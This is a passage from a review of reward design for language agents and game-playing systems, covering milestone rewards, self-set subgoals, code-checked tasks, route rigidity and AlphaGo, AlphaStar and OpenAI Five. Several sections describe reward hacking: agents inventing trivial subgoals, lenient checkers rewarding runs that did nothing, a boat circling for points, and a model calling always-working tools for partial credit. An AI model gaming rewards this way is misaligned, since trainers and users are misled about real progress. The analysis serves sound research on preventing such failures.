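Here *q* lies between −1 and 1. Better-supported actions get a higher *q* when the run's advantage is positive and a lower *q* when it is negative, which reduces their penalty. Suppose a successful run has an advantage of +1 and three of its actions have *q* values of 0.76, 0 and −0.76. The actions receive advantages of 1.15, 1 and 0.85. If the run had failed with an advantage of −1, the same actions would have received −0.85, −1 and −1.15.

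The weights always average 1 and stay between 0.6 and 1.4, so an unusual action in a run with a positive advantage keeps at least 60% of its credit. If a scrolling run and a searching run both succeed, their average credit is the same, whichever route the rules describe. ADMIRE would instead penalise whichever run departed from its list. TASPO can't help when every run fails, because it has no successful runs to draw rules from and all the advantages are zero.

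TASPO scored 86.3% on ALFWorld with a 3-billion-parameter agent, compared with 74.2% for GRPO. Yang and colleagues also gave the policy a whole successful run instead of the rules. It scored 79.2% with a randomly chosen run and 81.1% with the most similar one. The general rules worked better than either, but they were also the only guidance that the model had checked against each run. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the ban on mandatory plans contributed.

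The main results average three training runs, but the paper gives both 86.3% and 87.9% for what appears to be the same ALFWorld experiment, and its main text leaves two settings blank. The 1.6-point discrepancy is too small to explain the 12-point gain over GRPO, but the smaller differences are less certain.

### Why an agent might set easy goals

Suppose the phone agent in the note example names its own subgoals and earns 0.1 for each one it completes. Four runs fail. Two complete three sensible subgoals each and get as far as the delete dialog. The third names nine trivial subgoals, such as tapping the screen, and completes them all. The fourth completes none. The rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0, so the GRPO advantages are −0.23, −0.23, +1.61 and −1.15. Training would reinforce the run with trivial subgoals and discourage the two that nearly deleted the note.

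This can happen without the agent intending it, because once the agent names a few trivial subgoals by chance, training will make them more common. Rewarding the fraction of subgoals completed wouldn't help, because the agent could name one trivial subgoal, complete it and score 100%.

Goals can also be difficult but useless. Arranging a hundred notes in reverse alphabetical order takes skill, but it doesn't help an agent delete a note. A safeguard that removes only easy goals would keep this one.

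The idea of an agent setting its own goals is older than language agents. In asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017, one agent acts in an environment and another then tries to reach the same end state. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rewards encourage the first agent to do things that are hard to imitate. This discourages easy goals, and the first agent's run shows that the end state is reachable. But a hard goal isn't necessarily useful, since a randomly rearranged desktop is also hard to reproduce.

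### Choosing goals by learning progress

In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), an agent practises the goals on which its success rate is changing most. The agent chooses whole goals from a supplied list, not milestones within a task. Its language model has 248 million parameters, fewer than most of the agents in the other experiments have.

The agent acts in Little-Zoo, a text environment where it can pick up objects, grow plants and feed animals. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects, so a goal can be impossible because an object is missing. For example, the agent can't grow a lion without water, because the plants it needs along the way require water. The main experiment had 25,000 goals, and 80% of them were impossible. Only about 25 goals (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore.

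A second copy of the language model learns to predict how often the agent will reach each goal. The program keeps earlier versions of this predictor and calculates:

learning progress = |predicted success rate now − predicted success rate earlier|

A goal that the agent always reaches has a learning progress of 0, and so does an impossible one. A goal whose predicted success rate has risen from 20% to 50% has a learning progress of 0.3. A goal that the agent is forgetting, whose rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, has a learning progress of 0.2. If no other goal's rate has changed, an agent choosing by learning progress picks the first of these two goals 60% of the time and the second 40%. The agent picks all its goals at random at first, and this share falls to 20% during training. Even late in training, about 16% of its practice therefore goes to impossible goals.

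The predictor can generalise from one goal to similar ones, so the agent can estimate its progress on all 25,000 goals without trying each one repeatedly. Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with random selection and with a method that tracked every goal separately. Over 500,000 attempts and eight training runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-provided categories that reached at least 90% success in every category. A method that was given the correct categories, including one for all the impossible goals, learned faster.

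Choosing goals by learning progress steers an agent away from easy and impossible ones, but it doesn't measure whether a goal is useful. In Little-Zoo, the researchers supplied the goals and tested the agent on the same categories, so every achievable goal was worth learning. A phone agent that could invent its own goals might make steady progress at sorting notes and never learn to delete one.

The reward can also shrink as the agent improves. In *Agentic-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot training, a subgoal gets full weight when the robot almost never achieves it and almost none once the robot has mastered it. A language model writes the subgoals, but the same rule could apply to goals the agent sets. It would remove almost all of the reward for repeating an easy goal. Unlike a reward for learning progress, it would keep full weight on impossible goals. An agent could also still collect rewards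 by inventing new easy goals.

### Checking the goals with code

Zhou and colleagues have a language model write tasks for itself, along with programs that check whether it has completed them. These are whole tasks, so the agent still receives no reward for milestones on the way. The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, first explores the available tools as the challenger. It then writes four things:

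- an instruction, such as a request to return an order
- a program that checks the result
- an example solution
- three examples of failure.

A filter keeps a task only if the check accepts the example solution and rejects all three failures. The same model then attempts the tasks that pass, as the executor, and the researchers train it on its successful runs. With 800 tasks and 12,000 runs, this training raised the model's average success rate on existing test tasks from 12.0% to 23.5%.

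The gains varied widely across the four environments in the average. Success in web browsing rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, which accounts for more than 60% of the total gain. In airline customer service, it rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%.

Zhou and colleagues compared this method with PAE, an earlier method in which the same model proposes tasks and judges its own success without a checking program. PAE reached only 12.9%. But the checking programs may not explain the whole difference, because PAE's task proposer also doesn't explore the tools before writing a task.

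A more direct test compared versions of the filter. For each version, one of the researchers read 50 runs in the retail environment and judged whether the reward was right.

| Filter | Tasks that passed |
|---|---|
| Checking program runs | 47.7% |
| Example solution also passes | 9.5% |
| Failure examples also rejected | 5.2% |

Requiring a working example solution removed many impossible tasks, but it increased the number of runs that earned a reward without doing what the instruction asked. A check that accepts almost anything will also accept the example solution, so the filter kept lenient checks and discarded many strict ones. Some checks passed a run in which the agent did nothing. The easy-goal problem appeared even though the challenger had no incentive to set easy goals, since it was a fixed model that earned no reward for its tasks. After the failure examples were added, none of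 the 50 runs earned an undeserved reward, but a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 6%.

The full filter still let through tasks that the executor couldn't complete. For example, an instruction might ask it to return "one of my latest orders" when the checking program requires a particular one. The example solution can pass because it was written with knowledge of the answer, but the executor has no way to know which order is required.

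The agent also needs many tasks. On calculation tasks, collecting more runs of the same 200 tasks improved success on those tasks but slightly lowered it on the test set. With 800 tasks, more runs improved both. An agent that sets its own goals may therefore need a wide range of them, even if each can be checked reliably.

A checking program is usually harder to mislead than a language model that reads the run. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a milestone that requires repeated attempts to fix a program. An agent can run the same test command several times without changing anything, and a language model may count this as repeated attempts. The researchers added code that detects patterns such as repetition and commands that do nothing. These checks can only subtract reward, so the agent can't earn anything by satisfying them.

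A judge is even less independent when it is the agent itself. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) uses a "self-guidance" prompt to have the agent label each step of its run positive, neutral or negative, according to whether the step makes progress. The agent judges steps rather than declared goals, but its labels would need the same kind of outside check if it could earn positive ones more easily than it could make real progress.

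### Subgoals that earn nothing by themselves

Some language agents declare subgoals within a task but earn a reward only for finishing it. In Peng, Liu and colleagues' *HiPER* (2026), the agent decides at each turn whether to keep its current subgoal, writes a new one if not, and chooses an action.

A separate network predicts the final reward from each situation. The basic measure of a subgoal's value is how much this prediction changes while the subgoal is active:

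value of the subgoal = reward received + predicted reward when it ends − predicted reward when it began

Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of finishing the task when it declares the subgoal "find the mug" and a 60% chance once it has found the mug. Ignoring the discount, the subgoal's value is +0.2. If the agent instead declares "look around the room" and its chance stays at 40%, the value is 0, even if it completes the subgoal. If the predicted chances are accurate, an easy subgoal earns nothing unless it helps to finish the task.

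A 1.5-billion-parameter HiPER agent reached 95.3% in ALFWorld, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO, and a 7-billion-parameter agent reached 97.4%. Peng and colleagues report that the agents changed subgoals frequently early in training, then learned to keep each one for several steps. They conclude that an outcome reward can produce meaningful subgoals without any supervision of the subgoals.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of training, a small HiPER agent (0.6 billion parameters) replaced a subgoal it had set just one turn earlier on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. A subgoal that lasts for one action is little more than a description of that action. The agent still succeeded on 83.3% of ALFWorld tasks, so a high success rate doesn't show that the subgoals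 help.

The proposed remedy, STAC, adds a small penalty when the agent replaces a subgoal after one turn or keeps it for too long. The penalty affects only the decision to keep or replace the subgoal. It doesn't depend on what the subgoal is, so the agent can't avoid it by choosing an easier subgoal. The share of turns with early replacements fell to 7% in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop.

| Agent and environment | HiPER | STAC |
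|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B, ALFWorld | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B, WebShop | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B, ALFWorld | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B, WebShop | 1.8% | 17.6% |

Each figure averages three training runs. For the 0.6-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.2 to 16 points. In one of the HiPER runs, the agent stopped producing output in the required format, which may explain some of the difference. But the larger gains with Llama support the idea that an outcome reward gives a small agent little guidance on how to use its subgoals.

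In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), an agent in the survival game Craftax can temporarily pursue a goal it already knows how to reach, but it receives a reward only for the goal assigned at the start of the run. Repeatedly choosing an easy goal would therefore waste time without increasing the reward.

### Penalties without bonuses

Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, let the agent declare its subgoals and also decide when it has completed them. That would be an obvious opportunity for cheating if each completed subgoal earned a bonus. Instead, they add only penalties to the outcome reward, partly to reduce this risk. The agent loses reward when it does any of the following:

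- names an object that isn't in the environment
- repeats an action under the same subgoal and gets the same result
- ends a subgoal with a failed action, in a run that eventually succeeds
- leaves out a required part of its output.

An agent that declares a subgoal complete too early can also miss the outcome reward. After the agent declares a subgoal complete, the program replaces the detailed history of that stage with a short record. In one ALFWorld example, the task is to put two rolls of toilet paper in a toilet. A version of the agent trained without the progress-checking step moves on to placing the second roll before finding it, and fails. The full version keeps searching and succeeds.

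The full 3-billion-parameter agent scored 96.1% in ALFWorld and 64.8% in ScienceWorld. Without the penalties, it scored 90.3% and 57.0%. Without subgoals, it scored 73.9% and 43.1%, but that version also kept its entire history, so the drop reflects both the loss of planning and the longer record.

Diao and colleagues' penalties can also teach the agent to avoid repeating useless actions when every run in a group fails, because a step that repeats one scores lower than a step that doesn't. But two failed runs without such mistakes earn the same reward, even if one found the first roll of toilet paper and the other found nothing. Rewarding the discovery would give the first run a higher score, but it would require a test of progress that the agent couldn't pass just by declaring an easier subgoal.

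## Observations of trained agents: the annotated route or any valid route

An agent trained on milestones from one route can go wrong in three ways that a success rate doesn't distinguish. It may prefer the annotated route because it earns more reward there, though it can still use another. It may collect milestones without finishing the task. Or it may be unable to finish by any other route, so it fails when the annotated one is blocked.

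Suppose an agent is trained to delete notes, and its milestones describe searching for the note. If the agent prefers searching but can also find notes another way, it will scroll when the search button is removed. If it has learned to collect milestones, it might type the note's name, open the delete dialog and never confirm. If it can find notes only by searching, it will delete them reliably until the button is removed and then get stuck.

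While the button works, an agent that prefers it looks the same as one that cannot scroll. Even an agent that still scrolled once in every 100 runs would probably not scroll in any of a group of eight runs. Agents do leave the listed route, since about 40% of successful runs in MiRA's audit missed a subgoal and hits on ADMIRE's fixed list fell during training. But neither observation shows what an agent does when its usual route is blocked.

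### Collecting rewards without finishing

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. On a circle 20 metres across, each lap brings the bicycle about 20 metres closer to a distant goal and then takes it back. After ten laps, the agent has earned credit for about 200 metres of progress and is where it started. Potential-based shaping removes this incentive because the agent loses the reward it earned for approaching the goal when it moves away again.

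OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit them. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

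DeepMind (2020) calls the targets a shaping reward that changed the best policy. But according to OpenAI, they were the game's own scoring system, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The boat got no separate reward for finishing, so the case is more like the BEACON agent that Wang and colleagues trained without the whole-run comparison than like methods that add milestones to an outcome reward.

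Rewarding each milestone only once prevents endless loops, but an agent can still settle for partial credit. *TIER* gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to combine software tools. The reward totals 10 points: 1 for well-formed output, 3 for valid tool names and arguments, 1 for calls that run without errors, and 5 for the right answer. The right answer earns half the points because, when it earned a smaller share, the model learned to write valid calls that didn't answer the question.

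Even that weighting failed when the researchers removed the points for names and arguments. The model then sent most queries to a few tools that always ran, collecting the execution reward while answering wrongly. Its accuracy on one-step tasks was 87.3%, compared with 94.4% when the reward covered only format and the answer. No part of this reward described a route, so collecting partial credit is a separate problem from following an annotated route.

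### Narrow habits without milestones

An agent trained on an outcome reward can also settle on a single route. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld with GiGPO and no milestones. The agent succeeded in all eight runs of two tasks. To put a spray bottle in a cabinet, it took the same route, past the countertop and the dresser, in seven of the eight runs. To clean a ladle and put it on the dining table, it took the same six actions in every run.

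Fu and colleagues don't give the same measurements for the agent before training, so it may have had some of these habits already. Studies of reasoning models do measure the change. In *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), a vision-language model's reasoning became much less varied within the first 20 steps of GRPO training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made answers less varied even on questions the model hadn't solved. These models answered questions rather than acting in an environment, but the training works in much the same way.

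Rewarding intermediate steps doesn't have to worsen the loss of variety. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), models trained by Q-learning with rewards for intermediate steps, called process rewards, kept more varied outputs than models trained by policy gradient methods, which include GRPO. That comparison changes both the algorithm and the reward, so it doesn't show that the process rewards preserved variety. No published study appears to measure how many routes a language agent uses before and after training on milestones.

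### Closed locations and broken tools

Fu and colleagues also trained an agent to vary its routes. They describe each run by the share of its moves that went to each location, then calculate:

variety credit = average distance between this run and the others in its group

Suppose two runs visit the countertop, dresser and cabinet once each, and a third goes to the toilet and then the cabinet. The third run is a distance of 0.71 from each of the others, so it gets a credit of 0.71, while the other two get 0.35 each. The program standardises these credits and weights them by 0.5, which adds 0.71 to the third run's advantage and subtracts 0.35 from each of the others. The credit doesn't depend on success, so a failed run can get it by going somewhere unusual.

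They then tested both agents on 15 tasks where the agent could get a suitable object from either of two kinds of location. In one condition, the program closed one kind, and the agent found out only when it tried to go there. In another, that kind stayed open, but the instruction was to avoid it.

| Condition | Outcome reward only | With variety credit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing closed | 99.2% | 97.5% |
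| One kind of location closed | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| Instruction to avoid one kind | 77.1% | 85.4% |

The agent trained on the outcome alone lost about 21 points when locations closed. The loss was probably larger when the closed locations were the kind the agent normally used, because the average covers closures of each kind in turn, including one the agent might never have used. If the agent always went to the same kind, half of the cases would have been no harder than usual, and its success rate in the other half would have been about 57%.

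The variety credit seems to have helped, but the evidence is limited. The 7.5-point gain is 18 more successes in 240 runs, and those runs cover only 15 tasks and one trained agent per method. The experiment shows that an outcome reward doesn't prevent this kind of failure. Neither agent trained on milestones, so the results can't tell us whether a one-route list makes such failures more common.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on 400 tasks with simulated software tools. When a tool failed permanently with an error message, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 77% to 27%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 71% to 30%. A quarter of the tasks had no alternative tool, so the correct response in those tasks was to stop.

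In some of these failures, the agent could have used an alternative but didn't look for one. When the prompt warned that tools might fail and outlined how to recover, Claude's success rate rose from 27% to 39.5% and Gemini's from 30% to 42.5%. Larger models did somewhat better, but among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size raised the ordinary success rate by about 18 points and the rate of recovery from failures by only 5. Newer models may recover more often than these, which date from the first half of 2026.

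A changed interface can also make an agent fail when its usual route still works. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 15 simple tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in versions of apps that differed in colours, fonts, languages and content. Kimi-VL-3B's average success rate ranged from 4% to 63% across versions, although no version removed a button. Such an agent may just have trouble reading the screen. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) adds that studies of this kind rely on artificial or temporary changes, so they leave out lasting differences between users' apps.

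*TIER* comes closer to comparing rewards. It trained one copy of a model on an outcome reward and another on ToolRL, which rewards similarity to a reference solution, then tested both on an unfamiliar tool-use benchmark. On multi-turn conversations, the outcome-trained model scored 34.0% and the ToolRL model 0.4%, compared with 33.4% before training. But the ToolRL model also recognised only 0.8% of the cases where no tool was suitable, against 83.6% for the outcome-trained model. It had apparently learned to call a tool whatever the request, which is a different fault from learning only one route.

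The researchers also attribute ToolRL's failure on longer tasks to its penalties for valid alternatives. It scored 0% on tasks with five or six steps, but so did the outcome reward. On tasks with two to four steps, ToolRL scored 15% to 24%, compared with 0% to 3% for the outcome reward.

### A test with the annotated route blocked

A direct test would be to train agents on milestones from one route, block that route, and compare them with agents trained on the outcome alone. Agents that follow the annotated route should produce different results from agents that take any valid route. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such an experiment on language agents.

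| Behaviour | Annotated route open | Annotated route blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the annotated route | Finishes, mostly by that route | Finishes another way about as often as the outcome-trained agent |
| Collects milestones without finishing | Reaches many milestones but finishes few tasks | Still finishes few tasks |
| Can't finish another way | Finishes by the annotated route | Fails much more often than the outcome-trained agent |

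The comparison is fair only if blocking a route disrupts both agents. If the outcome-trained agent already tends to scroll, removing the search button does not affect it. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by breaking whichever of several equivalent tools the agent tries first. The same rule would force both agents to change route.

For example, suppose outcome-trained agents finish 90% of tasks under normal conditions and 75% after a forced change, while milestone-trained agents finish 95% and 45%. The outcome-trained agents lose 15 points and the milestone-trained agents lose 50, so the milestones would account for about 35 points of the loss. Without the outcome-trained agents for comparison, a researcher might attribute all 50 points to the milestones.

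One route may also be harder than the other, so the researchers could start from the same model and train some agents on milestones from the scrolling route and others on milestones from the search route. Fu and colleagues also replayed solutions to check that both routes worked and that their lengths differed by no more than two actions. The agents also need spare steps, because under a ten-step limit one wasted attempt could make an agent fail even if it knew another way.

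Two further conditions would help explain the failures. One would change the screen's appearance without blocking anything, to measure trouble with unfamiliar screens. The other would warn the agent that the usual route may be closed, to test whether it can use an alternative when prompted. Researchers could also record what the agent does at the blocked step, since an agent that keeps tapping where the search button used to be has a different problem from one that scrolls but selects the wrong note. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) sorts responses to a broken tool into using the designated replacement, using another reasonable tool, retrying the broken one, refusing, and anything else.

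### Penalising violations instead of rewarding a route

Developers can also avoid rewarding any particular route. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps the outcome reward and adds penalties for actions that break a rule, such as repeating a request that someone has just refused. A program checks each action against the rules and applies the penalty only to the action that broke one. In the note task, with a rule against deleting any other note, the agent would earn the same reward whether it scrolled, searched or used the file manager.

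In simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, agents trained on the outcome alone broke the rules in nearly every run. With RLVP, violations fell almost to zero and the agents still completed most tasks. Li and Shi also trained a 4-billion-parameter agent five times with each method on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per run, and productive actions rose from about 4 to 13. The success rate was 9.7% with RLVP and 12.2% without it, a difference within the noise.

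Because those success rates are low, it's unclear whether the method works as well for an agent that usually completes its tasks. People also had to write the rules. With penalties but no outcome reward, success fell to zero in every training run, because an agent can avoid breaking the rules by doing nothing.

RLVP also gives the agent credit for complying with a rule, for instance by checking a required condition before acting. This gives the agent something to do instead of the forbidden action, and training was slower and less stable without it. But if only some valid routes include a credited step, the credit favours those routes, just as an optional milestone would. Li and Shi phase out the credits and penalties once the agent complies reliably, which should limit this effect.

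### Rewarding shortcuts off the reference path

Haro, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation*, give a robot a reference path but don't reward it for following the path. The path, a list of 15 waypoints, is part of the robot's input. The main reward is for reaching the goal, and a smaller one encourages shortcuts:

shortcut reward = Δp if Δp > ε, otherwise 0

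Here Δp is the robot's progress along the reference path in one time step, as a share of the path's length, and ε is a threshold. Suppose a 40-metre path goes around a wall and the robot finds a gap in the wall. If the point on the path nearest the robot jumps from the 10-metre mark to the 30-metre mark in one step, Δp is 50%. Ordinary walking makes far less progress per step and earns nothing.

Some training paths include detours, and the program shifts waypoints at random, so a path may run through an obstacle. In simulated tests, a robot without a path reached the goal 83% of the time. The path-aware robot succeeded 87% of the time with the best path and 83% with a misleading one, so bad guidance did little harm. It also reached the goal in a maze where the reference path was blocked, but Haro and colleagues show this as an example and give no success rate.

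They tested several versions of the training with misleading paths.

| Training | Goals under 10 m away | 30–40 m | 60–70 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89% | 82% | 70% |
| No shortcut reward | 92% | 82% | 54% |
| No shifted waypoints | 29% | 24% | 18% |
| Best paths only, no shortcut reward | 63% | 25% | 5% |

Most of the robustness came from practising with flawed paths. The shortcut reward made a clear difference only on the longest routes. The last row is the most relevant to milestones. The robot in that row learned to follow the path rigidly without being rewarded for it, because following the path had always worked in training. A language agent whose usual buttons always work during training could develop the same habit under any reward.

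As written, the shortcut reward gives a robot credit for jumping forward along the path but does not penalize it for going back, so the robot could cross the same gap repeatedly to collect more reward, much as the bicycle circled. Haro and colleagues report no such behaviour, and the high success rates suggest that it was at most rare.

The idea is also harder to apply to software, because an agent that skips a milestone may leave out something necessary, whereas a robot can skip part of a path and lose nothing as long as it arrives. Practice with flawed guidance should transfer to software more easily. A developer could put milestone lists in a language agent's prompts, make some of them wrong or impossible to follow, and reward only task completion.

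### When the procedure is part of the task

Sometimes an agent should follow the annotated route even though another would produce the same result. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a file and verify an authorisation before uploading a report. If the scanning service is down, the agent could use another scanner or upload the file unscanned. Both options deliver the report, but only the first keeps the protection of a scan.

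Even here, the developer usually needs to require only part of the route. Once the task includes the rule, "an approved scanner has checked this file" is a landmark, but the developer can leave open which approved scanner the agent uses and the order of unrelated steps. Making the check a condition of success is safer than giving a bonus for it, because an agent that skips the check then can't earn the outcome reward.

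Agents may need to see such a step before they can learn it. In one of Li and Shi's experiments, an agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The agent never tried the required steps, so every method that relied on reward alone ended with a success rate of zero. Adding a single demonstration raised the success rate to 100% on new versions of the task.

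A blocked-route test must also follow these rules. If no approved scanner is available, the agent should stop and report the problem, and the test should score that as a success.

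## Game-playing systems: do human milestones limit agents to human strategies?

An agent rewarded for doing a task the way people do it might never find a better way. Game-playing systems from 2016 to 2019 are the clearest test of this, because researchers trained them with different amounts of human guidance and measured the results in wins and losses.

### The claim of a human ceiling

The claim is best known from the board game Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, warn that expert data may limit the performance of systems that learn from it. Their program, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say it is strong because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

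David Silver, who led that work, has since extended the argument to AI agents in general. In an essay excerpted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton predict that agents' rewards will come from their experience of the environment, "rather than coming from human prejudgement". Human-written milestones are clearly prejudgements, because someone decides in advance which states are worth reaching. The argument has also attracted investors. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's startup is valued at $5 billion and hopes to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

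There are three ways to use human guidance in training. Designers can have an agent start by imitating people, reward it for playing as people do, or restrict what it tries. Milestones are a form of reward, but the evidence from Go is mostly about imitation.

### Go: human games as a starting point

An early version of AlphaGo learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero instead started with random moves and learned only from games against itself, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

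AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. But the two programs differed in more than their use of human games. Silver and colleagues found that one change to the network's design added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. Another change added about 600 more.

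A third program, AlphaGo Master, is a better comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Master was rated 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185, and AlphaGo Zero won a match between them 89 games to 11. This is some evidence for the ceiling, although Master also used hand-made descriptions of the board, which could account for part of the gap.

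However, Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. If its human starting point limited its strength, that limit was well above the level of the best human players.

Imitation without further training was much more limiting. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. It chose the same move as a professional in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. A larger, stronger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, chose the professional's move in 51.3% of positions, so a stronger player didn't necessarily play less like a human.

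AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many human ideas, including standard openings, endgame play and several joseki (established sequences of moves in a corner), but it later abandoned some of them. After 47 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most was one common in professional games. It later switched to a variation that people hadn't known.

AlphaGo Zero also learned parts of Go in a different order from people. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture the other's stones, sometimes across the whole board. Beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Milestones based on the order in which people learn Go would have put ladders near the start. A detector that required the milestones to be reached in that order would then have given no credit for many things AlphaGo Zero learned before ladders.

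### StarCraft: a reward for following human build orders

DeepMind's AlphaStar comes closer to a test of milestones, because it earned rewards for following human strategies. It plays StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why they used human data. If an agent that has learned to fight with ground units tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often. It would need to carry out thousands of suitable steps before aircraft helped it win, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

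AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded games from players in the top 22%. It then played against other versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. During this stage, a penalty discouraged it from moving too far from the policy it had learned by imitation.

The main agents also practised particular human strategies. Before a game, the program drew a strategy from a human recording and gave it to the agent as part of its input. The strategy consisted of the first 20 units and buildings in order, plus a record of everything that appeared during the game. The agent earned extra reward for staying close to it, according to two measures:

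- edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the agent's build order into the human one
- Hamming distance, the number of items that appeared in one game but not the other.

For example, suppose the human built a depot, a barracks and a refinery, in that order. An agent that builds the depot, the refinery and then the barracks has an edit distance of 2 and a Hamming distance of 0. An agent that builds the depot and then two barracks has an edit distance of 1 and a Hamming distance of 1, although it never builds a refinery. The edit distance depends on order, like ADMIRE's detector, but one change doesn't block credit for everything after it.

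Each reward was active only 25% of the time. If the program switched them on independently, both were off about 56% of the time. The strategy also changed from game to game, so AlphaStar practised many annotated routes instead of one. Vinyals and colleagues used these rewards partly to keep its play varied, whereas a single milestone list tends to make play less varied.

They tested what each use of human data contributed. On the table's rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0, the game's "very easy" computer player scores 418, and its "elite" computer player scores 603.

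| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the imitated policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies added | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was much worse than the easiest computer player. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points, and the penalty that kept the agent near human play added another 380. The human strategies added 140 points, enough to win about 60% of games against the version without them. This last step seems to include both the strategy input and the rewards for following it, so the rewards' separate contribution is unknown.

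These experiments used one map, one type of match and at most 10 billion training steps, so they don't show that an agent without human data could never learn the game. In addition, the test opponents came from training that used human data, and some followed human strategies that the researchers had picked. The test may therefore have favoured agents that had learned from human play.

AlphaStar surpassed the level of the players it imitated, even though the full system used human guidance. After imitation alone, it had an average rating of 3,699 on the game's public ladder, above 84% of players. After the full training, its ratings were between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played, above 99.8% of players. It chose its own strategies in these games.

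But AlphaStar didn't clearly surpass the best people. Dario Wünsch, a professional player on the research team, had a rating of 6,336. The researchers also limited how fast AlphaStar could act and how much of the map it could see at once, so human guidance isn't the only possible reason it didn't clearly surpass them. The mix of units it built changed during training, but that doesn't show how many of its strategies were new to human players.

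### Dota 2: rewards for events that players value

Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained OpenAI Five without imitation, but with a reward based on human judgement (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's main building. A game takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for the agent.

The team wrote the reward at the start of the project, based on their own familiarity with the game. Winning earned each hero 5 points and destroying a barracks earned 6, while a hero lost 1 point for dying. Heroes also earned small amounts for collecting gold and gaining experience.

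A barracks was worth more than victory on paper, but every reward except the one for winning or losing shrank during the game:

reward × 0.6^(minutes played ÷ 10)

After 30 minutes, a barracks was worth 1.3 points and winning was still worth 5. Berner and colleagues used this formula because heroes become more powerful and collect more rewards as the game goes on. Without it, the agent would have neglected the early game.

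The reward resembled potential-based shaping but, unlike it, could have changed which policy was best. For example, a hero kept the reward for collecting gold even after losing that gold.

Even so, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. It also played differently from people in some ways. It moved heroes around the map more often, used up resources more readily and attacked with badly injured heroes when the risk was worth taking. Like "note in view", most of its rewards were for results, such as destroying a tower, and left open how to achieve them.

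Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment that rewarded the agent only for winning or losing. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on a skill scale where that program scores about 100 and an 8.3-point lead means winning about 80% of games. But it learned much more slowly than with the full reward. It seemed weaker early in the game, though it learned to coordinate fights near the end.

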